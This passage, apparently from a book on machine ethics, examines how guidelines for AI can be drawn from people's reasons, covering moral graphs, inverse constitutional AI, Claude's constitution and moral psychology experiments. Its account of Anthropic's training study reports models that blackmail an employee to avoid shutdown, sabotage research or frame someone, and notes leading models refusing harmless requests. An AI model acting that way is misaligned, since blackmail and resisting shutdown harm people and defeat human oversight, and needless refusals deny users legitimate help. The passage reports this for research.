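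His objection concerns responsibility. Some supporters of the theory hold that tracking helps to identify who is responsible for what a system does. They argue that if a car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is in control and is responsible for the result. This requires the reasons to be the driver's own. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it. For example, I have a reason to visit a woman because she is my mother, and a stranger does not have that reason. If the reason is only that the visit would make somebody happy, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarianism implies that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

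Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in doing so.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

The account therefore conflicts with utilitarianism and with every other theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. Suppose the car responds to the danger to the cyclist by swinging wide, and injures someone on the far side of the road. For a utilitarian, that danger is as much a reason for the passenger and the car's designer as for the cyclist, so the car's tracking it does not single out any of them.

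Veluwenkamp considered three ways to avoid the problem. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject a widely held family of moral theories. They could let systems track motives, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility from which the condition came. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely only on tracing for that. He found this last option the most plausible.

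It also suits the driving research best, since the Delft group mainly uses tracking to decide how a car should behave. But if reasons are facts that can count for everyone, weighting people becomes hard to justify. The group describes the driver as wanting to save time "while still maintaining safety", and the policymaker's double line exists for everyone's safety. All three people therefore have a reason to protect the cyclist, yet the danger to the cyclist affects only the cyclist's score, which has a weight of one third. A formula that weighted reasons instead of people, as the genetic algorithm did in the cake example, would avoid this problem.

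### Who speaks for the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues recruited people for their knowledge of automated vehicles, and nobody took part as a representative of cyclists. But three experts gave the cyclist's stress at having a car close behind as a reason to overtake. The scoring papers cite a field test that offers some independent support, in which cyclists changed their riding, for instance by speeding up, when a vehicle followed them for a long time. However, a stressed cyclist might prefer the car to drop back rather than pass closely, and the experts' answers do not establish which cyclists prefer.

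Experts can speak for other people more readily about reasons than about priorities. A normative reason is a fact, so an expert who isn't a cyclist can still report that close following frightens cyclists, as long as this is true. Experts may even know of risks that most cyclists have never considered, though how far to trust what anyone says in an interview is a separate question. But expertise in motion planning gives no one special authority on how much a cyclist's fear should count against a passenger's need to get to a meeting, and the people who bear the consequences of that decision have a claim to be heard on it.

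The experts' backgrounds may also have affected the ranking. The only one who thought the car should obey the double line was the specialist in law, and a panel with six lawyers might have ranked the law much higher. A panel of cyclists might have put a minimum passing distance ahead of efficiency.

One of the later questions asked the experts to imagine being the cyclist and to rate how far the car had considered their wish to feel safe. It would be better to ask people who cycle on such roads the same questions about the same video, and to compare their rankings with those of passengers and experts. For future research, Suryana and colleagues suggest including regulators, insurers and urban planners, and testing the guidelines with users and developers, but they do not mention cyclists.

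## Guidelines for language models drawn from people's stated values

People ask chatbots for advice on almost everything, so no panel of experts could speak for everyone affected. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, consulted members of the public. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant about what an AI should consider in a difficult conversation and writes up the answer as a "values card". Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context, and a program combines their judgements into a graph.

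The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, did the work with a grant from OpenAI. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The researchers chose these questions because they were divisive.

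### What a card records

Many people answer questions about abortion with a slogan, which gives a chatbot little help in talking to a frightened girl. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted something more specific, so they used the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value.

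A values card has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Such lists can distinguish values that share a name. For instance, two people may both value honesty, but one attends to how strong her evidence is and the other to how a listener might misread her.

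An item on a card names a kind of fact to look for, so it is closer to one of the robot childminder's factors than to a reason. Unlike a factor, it may leave open which side that fact favours.

### One interview

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, conducted the interviews. If a participant offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good it protects, when she had lived by it, or what someone she admires would pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card.

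In the one interview published in full, a Christian woman said that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred, the baby feels pain and has a soul, and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about a decision of her own, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She remembered being scared and not considering the full outcome, and said she now turns to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot used her answers to write a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

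The card leaves out the reasons she began with. One was that the baby feels pain. If true, this would count against an abortion whatever the girl believes, but the card directs attention only to the girl's beliefs. Klingefjord and colleagues would see this as progress, because they think many value conflicts are illusory and disappear once people look behind their slogans. That is plausible for slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice", but less so for a claim about pain, which is an ordinary reason that someone could check and dispute.

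She also objected that the card covered Muslims and Buddhists, because she could not encourage them to follow religions she considers false. The chatbot answered that her card would guide only its conversations with her. This was misleading, since the project aimed to produce one model for people of all ideologies and cultures, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial. She then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it. The published card does not include her condition.

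### Merging similar cards

To find out which values people share, a program compares each new card with a pool of existing ones. It converts the cards' lists into numbers, with similar texts close together, and a language model then checks whether any nearby card expresses the same value. Two cards match only if a person following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things, and whoever wrote one would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. If the program finds a match, the participant sees the existing card in place of her own and rates how well it represents her.

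The trial had 500 participants and ended with 85 cards, or nearly six people to a card, which is a lot of merging for such a strict test. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merged cards, 95 per cent felt well represented. But a participant who has just spent several minutes on a theme may accept a polished card on the same theme, even if she would have written something different.

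### Which value is wiser

The next step is to rank the cards, as the homework question illustrates. One card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models and strategies for instilling discipline. To compare it with "Igniting Curiosity", GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who moves from the first value to the second. The person realises that both values are about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. Role models still matter, but now they include people who are curious. Participants read the story and said whether the person had become wiser. They agreed that the person had, so the graph has an arrow from discipline to curiosity for problems with a child's motivation.

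Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against further concerns. Participants did not consider curiosity wiser than a healthy family environment, or the reverse. Someone who moves from one to the other has started to care about something else, so the graph does not rank the two values.

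An arrow resembles a priority between reasons. It applies only in a named context, so it allows for exceptions that the robot on the bridge could not learn. However, a less wise value is supposed to have nothing left to contribute, unlike a defeated reason. This seems too strong even in the homework example, because the parent may still need some discipline tonight if the boy has an exam tomorrow.

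The stories are the weakest part of the method. Each one is written to favor moving in one direction, and GPT-4 both chose the pairs and wrote the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledged they did not know how far a convincing story could sway people. One could test this by showing other participants a story written to favor the opposite direction, in which a parent learns that curiosity without discipline leaves every project unfinished. If a majority called that parent wiser too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the two values.

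### From arrows to a ranking

If most participants who judge a pair agree, their judgement becomes an arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues then rank the cards with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages by the links between them. In its basic form, the score of a card v is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

N is the number of cards, and d is usually 0.85. The sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows that leave u.

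Suppose there are only three cards, and participants judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A. B scores 0.15/3 = 0.05. A scores 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.093, and D scores 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.093 = 0.129. In a simple count of votes, A and D would tie with one each. PageRank puts D first because D was judged wiser than A, which was judged wiser than B.

Unlike the precedent model, this ranking assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this assumption over a single step but said it needed more research. The ranking relies heavily on the assumption because 85 cards form 3,570 pairs and the graph has only 100 arrows. A card's position therefore depends partly on which comparisons GPT-4 proposed.

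### What the trial found

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and half finished within 15 minutes. The trial took place in 2023, so its results reflect an early generation of chatbots. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent said they felt well represented, 70.3 per cent that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent that they had gained respect for the other participants. The graph contained one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to their starting point, and the researchers ignored it.

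They also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, using collective constitutional AI, a method in which participants propose statements and vote on them. Statements with broad support become principles for a model. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy they compared, such as whether people trusted the process. In an earlier study, the other method had produced the statement "The AI should be fun", so it is understandable that people preferred a card that described their own concerns. But their satisfaction does not show that a chatbot following the cards would give better advice.

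Klingefjord and colleagues describe another figure in two ways. In the main text, they report that 89 per cent of participants agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix, they cite the same figure as the share who endorsed a wiser card ahead of their own. These claims are different, because a participant could accept her card's position as fair without agreeing that another card was wiser.

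They hoped that the graph would identify expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The card that came up most often among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, although it fell slightly when votes were counted directly. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one card, which came up in 22 per cent of those conversations, or about 13. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card had also once expected to have an abortion, so people with relevant experience do not all draw the same lesson from it.

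Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them by asking participants to pick wise values for their own scenario from a mixed set. Participants chose cards from the same scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that the cards generalise. It may also mean that the cards are vaguer than intended, since a card that fits abortion, homework and a riot equally well gives little guidance on any of them. The program had also selected cards similar to each participant's own, which would narrow the difference between the two rates.

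### Whether anyone has trained a model on the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work but described how it could be done. At each point in a conversation, a program would identify the context and look up the highest-ranked card for that context. People or a language model would then rate possible answers by how well they follow the card, and the ratings would serve as rewards. The researchers tried the graph without training, but only as a demonstration in a single conversation between one of them and a GPT-4 that looked up suitable cards at each turn. The conversation was about a child who does not want to take his Ritalin.

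In 2024 they were preparing to train a model on a new, larger graph. In his grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord had promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. In his final report, he gives no results and says the money had come from other sources. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated *Research Applications* page lists training on a large synthetic graph as work in progress and a comparison with other methods as a draft.

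The institute did release a small model in 2024. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* page, its developers collected and generated difficult questions, then used a chain of prompts to work out what deserved attention in each. They trained the model on the resulting answers. The considerations therefore came from a language model, not from the 500 Americans. The model also labels passages of its answers with the value that inspired them, but it has no accompanying paper to show whether the labels are accurate.

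*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider family of approaches that includes moral graphs as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. None of these publications reports a model trained on the graph from the 2023 trial, so nobody has shown that such training would improve a chatbot's behaviour.

### Principles inferred from people's choices

Interviews are slow, and developers already have large collections of simpler judgements, in which someone picked the better of two answers to a question. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover written principles from such choices. They call this the inverse of constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution.

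Their goal is a list of at most n principles that makes a language model agree with the original choices as often as possible:

maximise agreement(p₀, p(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p₀ stands for the choices people made, c for the list, and p(c) for the choices a language model makes when it follows the list. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
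2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle gives the right choice, the wrong choice or no answer.
5. The program discards principles that do not help or that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs, and keeps those with the most right choices minus wrong ones.

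Findeis and colleagues tested the method on 648 pairs with human judgements. In each run they extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with people about as often with the principles as without them, since its training had already given it similar preferences. To see whether the principles carried any information, they reversed every human choice and reran the experiment. GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles and 66 per cent with principles extracted from those choices. On the full set, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

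The principles clearly had an effect, but they failed to capture much of the information in the choices. A model that agrees with 27 per cent of reversed choices could reach about 73 per cent by always picking the answer it would otherwise reject, so the whole list did worse than the single instruction "do the opposite" could have done. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same reversed principles, so a list's success depends on the model given the list.

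| | Moral Graph Elicitation | Inverse Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Interviews, and judgements about which value is wiser | Choices between two answers |
| What a language model supplies | Questions, the wording of the cards, and stories | Candidate principles, and a test of each |
| What comes out | Values cards, ranked by context | A short list of principles |
| How the researchers checked it | Whether participants endorsed the result | Whether the list reproduced the choices |

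High agreement would still not show that the principles are people's reasons. As Findeis and colleagues acknowledge, different lists can fit the same choices, just as different weights fitted the care robot's verdicts. The choices may also reflect motives that nobody would offer as a justification. For example, people sometimes prefer an assertive answer to a true one, and the method could turn that habit into the principle "choose the more assertive answer". The method is therefore useful for finding biases in training data, but adopting its list as guidelines would be risky without first asking people whether they stand by each principle. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether preferences are concrete expressions of values.

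### Guidelines that state their reasons

A developer can also write the guidelines itself and explain them to the model. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic used to train its language model Claude on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) replaced the list in January. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and tries to explain any rules it does set. The company wants Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action in situations the rules don't cover. Anthropic compares this with trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them a checklist.

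The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text to generate training examples and rank answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on explicit rules alongside background values. OpenAI invites public feedback on the Model Spec.

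An example from Edelman and colleagues shows how adding a reason to an instruction could help a model follow it. A student asks for the answers to a take-home exam from a chatbot instructed to be helpful. The chatbot could help the student pass by supplying the answers or help the student learn by refusing. If the instruction also explained that help with schoolwork should serve learning, the model could explain the concepts and leave the answers to the student. It could still give answers to a teacher preparing a marking guide, because the reason does not count against that.

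Edelman and colleagues doubt that more text is enough, arguing that plain language does not specify how helpfulness, learning and integrity relate, so a model has to interpret them afresh in each context. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 analysis of developers' specifications, found evidence of this problem in existing guidelines, where some principles contradict one another or allow several interpretations. Anthropic explains in a blog post on the same research that the training signal becomes mixed when two valid principles conflict and the text does not settle which prevails. Guidelines therefore need to state which principles take priority, as well as the reasons behind them.

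The reasons in Claude's constitution are also Anthropic's own. The document resembles a reason-based principle in form, but Anthropic did not derive it from the justifications of the people Claude advises.

### Training with and without reasons

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

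| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An assistant resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An assistant advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant resisted temptation in every example in the second and third rows, but the two rows differed in how fully it explained its verdicts. To get the fuller explanations, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples an extra instruction, which they removed before training. They repeated some of the measurements with sets of exactly 8,000 examples and got similar results.

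The last row is more striking because none of those examples show an AI being tempted. Instead, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. This suggests that a model can learn the right answers to a set of cases without learning what those answers have in common.

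Neither set of examples was a list of rules, so this is still not a comparison of rules alone with rules and their reasons. The most effective extra instruction also included opposing deception, following established norms and leaving final decisions to humans, and any of these could have changed the examples in ways other than adding reasons. The advice examples have a similar problem. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent without a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, but the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasoning. A cleaner test would train one copy of the model on a set of rules, a second on the same rules with their reasons, and a third on the same rules with irrelevant text of equal length.

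Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This result supports teaching the constitution as a whole, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from the reasons in it.

### Reciting a reason and acting on it

A model trained on explanations might learn only to produce them, so it could tell a user why blackmail is wrong and still commit it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for a link between what models knew and how they behaved. Among models trained on documents about the constitution, those that recalled its content better also answered open questions about values better and resorted to blackmail less. The researchers concluded that the models had partly internalised the text. But the models had been trained on different amounts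 and kinds of documents, and better documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

However, when the researchers asked models what Claude thinks and then what "you" think, the answers differed, even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore describe the values of a character called Claude but answer differently for itself. *SpecEval* (2025) also describes significant gaps between developers' published guidelines and what their models do. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's older *Wise AI* evaluation, GPT-4 showed a good understanding of morally significant situations but generally did not respond to them appropriately.

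The models that chose blackmail are harder to interpret. In a typical answer, the model wrote that using Kyle's affair could count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area and went ahead, because a shutdown would end its assigned mission of serving American interests. The moral reason it stated may have had no effect on its choice, or it may have given that reason some weight but given the mission more, in which case the fault was in its priorities. After training on the advice examples, the model considered the same option, rejected it as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. A change in its priorities would explain this answer, but so would having learned to refuse and to justify its refusals.

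*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way to train for the connection directly, by rewarding a model when its stated rules match its behaviour. The training used 756 examples from eight categories of request. Consistency also improved in two categories that the researchers had held back, and for principles that had not appeared in training. However, a model can become more consistent by changing its explanations to fit its behaviour, and a model that states a bad rule and follows it is still consistent. GRACE, the architecture behind the imaginary therapy assistant, depends less on this consistency because its guard is separate from the language model.

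A better test would vary the reason and keep everything else the same, as the tracking condition suggests. Suppose a model refuses to answer the take-home exam because this would be unfair to the other students. The researcher then adds that the teacher has allowed the whole class to use chatbots. If the model still refuses and cites fairness, it is not acting on the reason it gives. The blackmail scenarios cannot test for this because the reason against blackmail is present in all of them. The 2025 analysis of specifications provides some indirect evidence. Every leading model it examined refused some harmless requests, seemingly applying a rule where the reason for it was absent.

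## Whether people's justifications can be trusted and combined

The reason a person or a language model gives for a choice may have had no effect on it. For example, a father might say his daughter can watch a film because she has finished her homework, when he is letting her watch it because he is tired of arguing. Every method that collects people's reasons treats them as evidence of what matters in a case, and several experiments help show how reliable that evidence is.

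### Principles people apply but cannot state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three principles about harm:

- Action principle: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than the same harm from a failure to act.
- Intention principle: harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.
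- Contact principle: harm through physical contact with the victim is worse than the same harm without contact.

They recruited people through a website and analysed the answers of 332 who finished the whole test. Participants rated what someone did in each scenario from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, and the two scenarios in a pair differed in only one respect. In four of them, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

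- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into its path, which slows it down.
- Evan drops the man into its path by pulling a lever.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man dropping into its path, but does not.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track. The lever also drops a man onto that track, and the boxcar hits him.

Comparing Evan with Frank tests the contact principle, comparing him with Jeff tests the action principle, and comparing him with Dennis tests the intention principle. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings clearly differed in the direction the principle predicts.

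The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs of scenarios that they had rated in line with a principle, and asked them to justify the difference in their ratings. A justification was sufficient if it named a factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings. The table gives the percentage of justifications of each kind, and one justification could count as several kinds.

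| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81 | 32 | 60 |
| Could not account for the ratings | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Denied any moral difference | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Claimed a slip, or added facts to the story | 10 | 29 | 32 |

The intention principle influenced people's verdicts, but most people could not state it. Many could state the contact principle, but some would not stand by it, including one who wrote that the view was "hard to justify now".

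A design team that collected only justifications would therefore often miss the intention principle, while a team that learned only from verdicts would pick up the contact principle. The second team's rescue robot might then treat pushing a man with its arm as worse than injuring him just as badly with a remote-controlled door, a distinction many people would reject once they saw it. A team could find both problems by comparing verdicts with justifications.

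The experiment has limits. Participants saw the two scenarios side by side when they justified their ratings, so they may have worked out the action principle only then. Cushman and colleagues accepted that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The rating differences were also small. In five of the six intention pairs they averaged half a point or less on the seven-point scale, and such a slight difference may be hard to explain. However, the gap between the principles remained when the researchers allowed for the size of the differences.

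The verdicts themselves seem robust. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a larger web study, again found that verdicts fitted the doctrine of double effect. It reported that they varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

It is less clear that the unstated principle is a moral one. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and omitting, and between means and side effects, also affect non-moral judgements, and presented evidence that they influence moral verdicts through these judgements. If so, when people leave the intention principle out of their justifications, their verdicts may partly reflect how they perceive causes and intentions in general, rather than a moral reason they forgot to state.

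### Running out of reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt drew the broader conclusion that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and come up with reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report from a university psychology department. The researchers interviewed 31 students about a story in which Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister, have sex once on holiday. They use contraception, keep the night secret and feel closer afterwards.

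When students condemned this, an interviewer challenged their reasons. If they mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out a pregnancy. At the start, 20 per cent of the students said what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and at the end 32 per cent did. Many of the rest said they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

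Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students did have reasons, because they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences.

They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told the students that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 21 changed their verdict, and 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standard they were dumbfounded. But when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those who had dropped their reasons said they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed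 to answer as if there were no harm.

Some even dropped reasons that the interviewer had not refuted. One possible reason was that the siblings could have been harmed. Showing that no harm happened does not refute this, just as getting home safely does not excuse drunk driving.

In a third study, of 53 students, the researchers looked for people who had no supporting reason. To qualify, a student had to believe that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had still condemned the act. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

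This is a strong objection to Haidt's interview, but the figure of 1 in 53 is weak evidence of how people behave when they run out of reasons, because only three students genuinely disapproved without a supporting reason. Royzman and colleagues also acknowledged that people tend to infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have first decided that the act was wrong and predicted a damaged relationship as a result. The prediction would still be a reason, but an engineer who wants to use it should check whether it is true.

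Cushman and colleagues objected instead that the students' verdicts required no principle more complicated than "sex between siblings is wrong", which all of them could state. The interviewer was asking why the principle holds, and people can recognise a reason without having a theory of why it is a reason, as with the drowning child.

Other researchers have been slow to replicate the original interviews. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) noted that direct evidence for the effect was limited to that one study. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts, and a 2023 study by McHugh and colleagues supports an effect of this kind. This suggests that finding a reason takes more attention than reaching a verdict, so a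 nurse interviewed in the middle of a round may struggle to give reasons.

The interviewer's manner can also affect the reasons people give. Persistent questioning made people withdraw good reasons without changing their minds. A chatbot's questions may have had a similar effect on the Christian woman it interviewed about abortion, since her values card left out the reasons she started with.

### Defending the opposite view

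Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick in an experiment reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

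Some of the statements on the first page were on a slip of paper that came off when participants folded the page behind the clipboard. This revealed the same list with some statements reversed. A participant who had strongly agreed that surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now found her mark beside the claim that it "ought to be permitted". The researchers asked her to read three of her answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explain them.

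Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and half of the reversed statements about current issues. The researchers counted a correction even if a participant first reported a suspicion after learning of the trick. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters, who did not know which answers the researchers had reversed, read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

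People noticed more reversals of their strong opinions, those marked near the ends of the scale, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals at the very ends. Those who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than anyone else.

Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that the effect has been replicated in a variety of domains, and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* extended the method to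 politics. These studies make the Swedish result more credible, although they did not repeat the moral survey.

Hall and colleagues saw some support for Haidt's idea that people form their reasons after making a judgment, but they also saw a problem with it. If a gut feeling had produced the original answer, defending the opposite should have felt wrong. They suggested that the participants might be open-minded about complicated questions with arguments on both sides.

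That suggestion matters for machines because collecting reasons and ranking them are separate steps. A woman who opposes surveillance may defend it, after the trick, by saying that it helps to catch terrorists. If that is true, it is a reason for surveillance whichever side she takes. The trick changed her view of which reasons outweigh the others. People's answers may therefore be a better guide to which reasons exist than to how they rank.

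This is a problem for systems that take a priority from one remark, as the robot childminder does with a parent's decision and the robot on the bridge does with a correction. A simple precaution would be to ask again on another day, with the question worded the other way round, and to record only the priorities that are the same both times.

### Justification as a public standard

One reply to these experiments is that a justification does not have to describe what caused a verdict. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a year later, and the proof is just as good as if there had been no guess. Likewise, even if the nurse let the patient skip his pill because she was behind on her round, his request not to be woken is still a reason to let him sleep.

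Once the nurse has cited the patient's request, her colleagues can check whether the patient made it. They can also ask whether such a request would justify skipping a heart drug, and hold the nurse to her answer next week. Used this way, a justification is a public standard that people can challenge and apply to one another, regardless of what the speaker was thinking. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that machines' decisions should be traceable to explicit justifications and open to challenge.

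The contact principle shows the benefit of asking people to justify their verdicts. Their verdicts followed the principle, but some people gave it up when they had to defend it, so a guideline should probably leave it out.

Given this reply, justifications can still be used to write guidelines. The York group's care-robot rules need reasons that carers and patients will accept after discussion, regardless of what first made somebody think of an exception. Justifications can also still be used in explanations and appeals, because a customer whose parcel is late can judge whether a collapsed man was a good enough reason for the delay. The childminder's record of decisions remains usable too, provided that the father will stand by his reason when the robot describes a harder case to him.

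The reply does not help anyone who wants to know what people really value or to predict what they would decide. A values card may describe a consideration that its owner endorses but seldom acts on. Justifications also do not reveal a bias that nobody admits to. Suppose nurces accept refusals from polite patients more often than from rude ones, and cite respect for autonomy every time they accept one. Each justification is sound, and only comparing the nurses' verdicts would show that they treat the two groups differently.

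A public standard also has to be tested against real challenges. Nobody challenged the people in the park, and Haidt's interviewer challenged students in a way that led them to abandon good reasons. A better challenge, like the exam test for language models, would be to remove the stated reason, keep everything else the same and ask for a new verdict. If the nurse would let the patient sleep even if he hadn't asked, the team should look for another reason.

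### Three advisers and one refusal

Even sincere and well-tested reasons can be hard to combine. Suppose a patient in a care home refuses to let a doctor examine a wound. The home's policy is that its robot should override a refusal and call the doctor if and only if the risk is serious and the refusal is uninformed. The robot consults three advisers, Ana, Ben and Chloe.

| | Is the risk serious? | Is the refusal uninformed? | Override it? |
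|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the policy. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If each adviser answered each question by tossing a coin, the dilemma would occur about 9 per cent of the time, in 6 of the 64 possible sets of answers.

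The robot could let the advisers vote on each of the two conditions and apply the policy to the results. It would call the doctor and could explain why, but it would override a patient's refusal when two of its three advisers think it should not.

Or the advisers could vote on the verdict. The robot would respect the refusal, as most of them want, but it would have no justification that most of them accept. If the patient's daughter asks why nobody called a doctor, the robot cannot say that the risk was slight, which only Chloe believes, or that her mother understood what she was refusing, which only Ben believes. A system that learns from reasons would also have only the verdict to record.

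Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each adviser has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each condition, and that their errors are independent. The chance of reaching the right decision is then:

| The truth about the patient | Vote on conditions | Vote on verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
| Only one holds | 91% | 93% |
| Neither holds | 98.9% | 99.5% |

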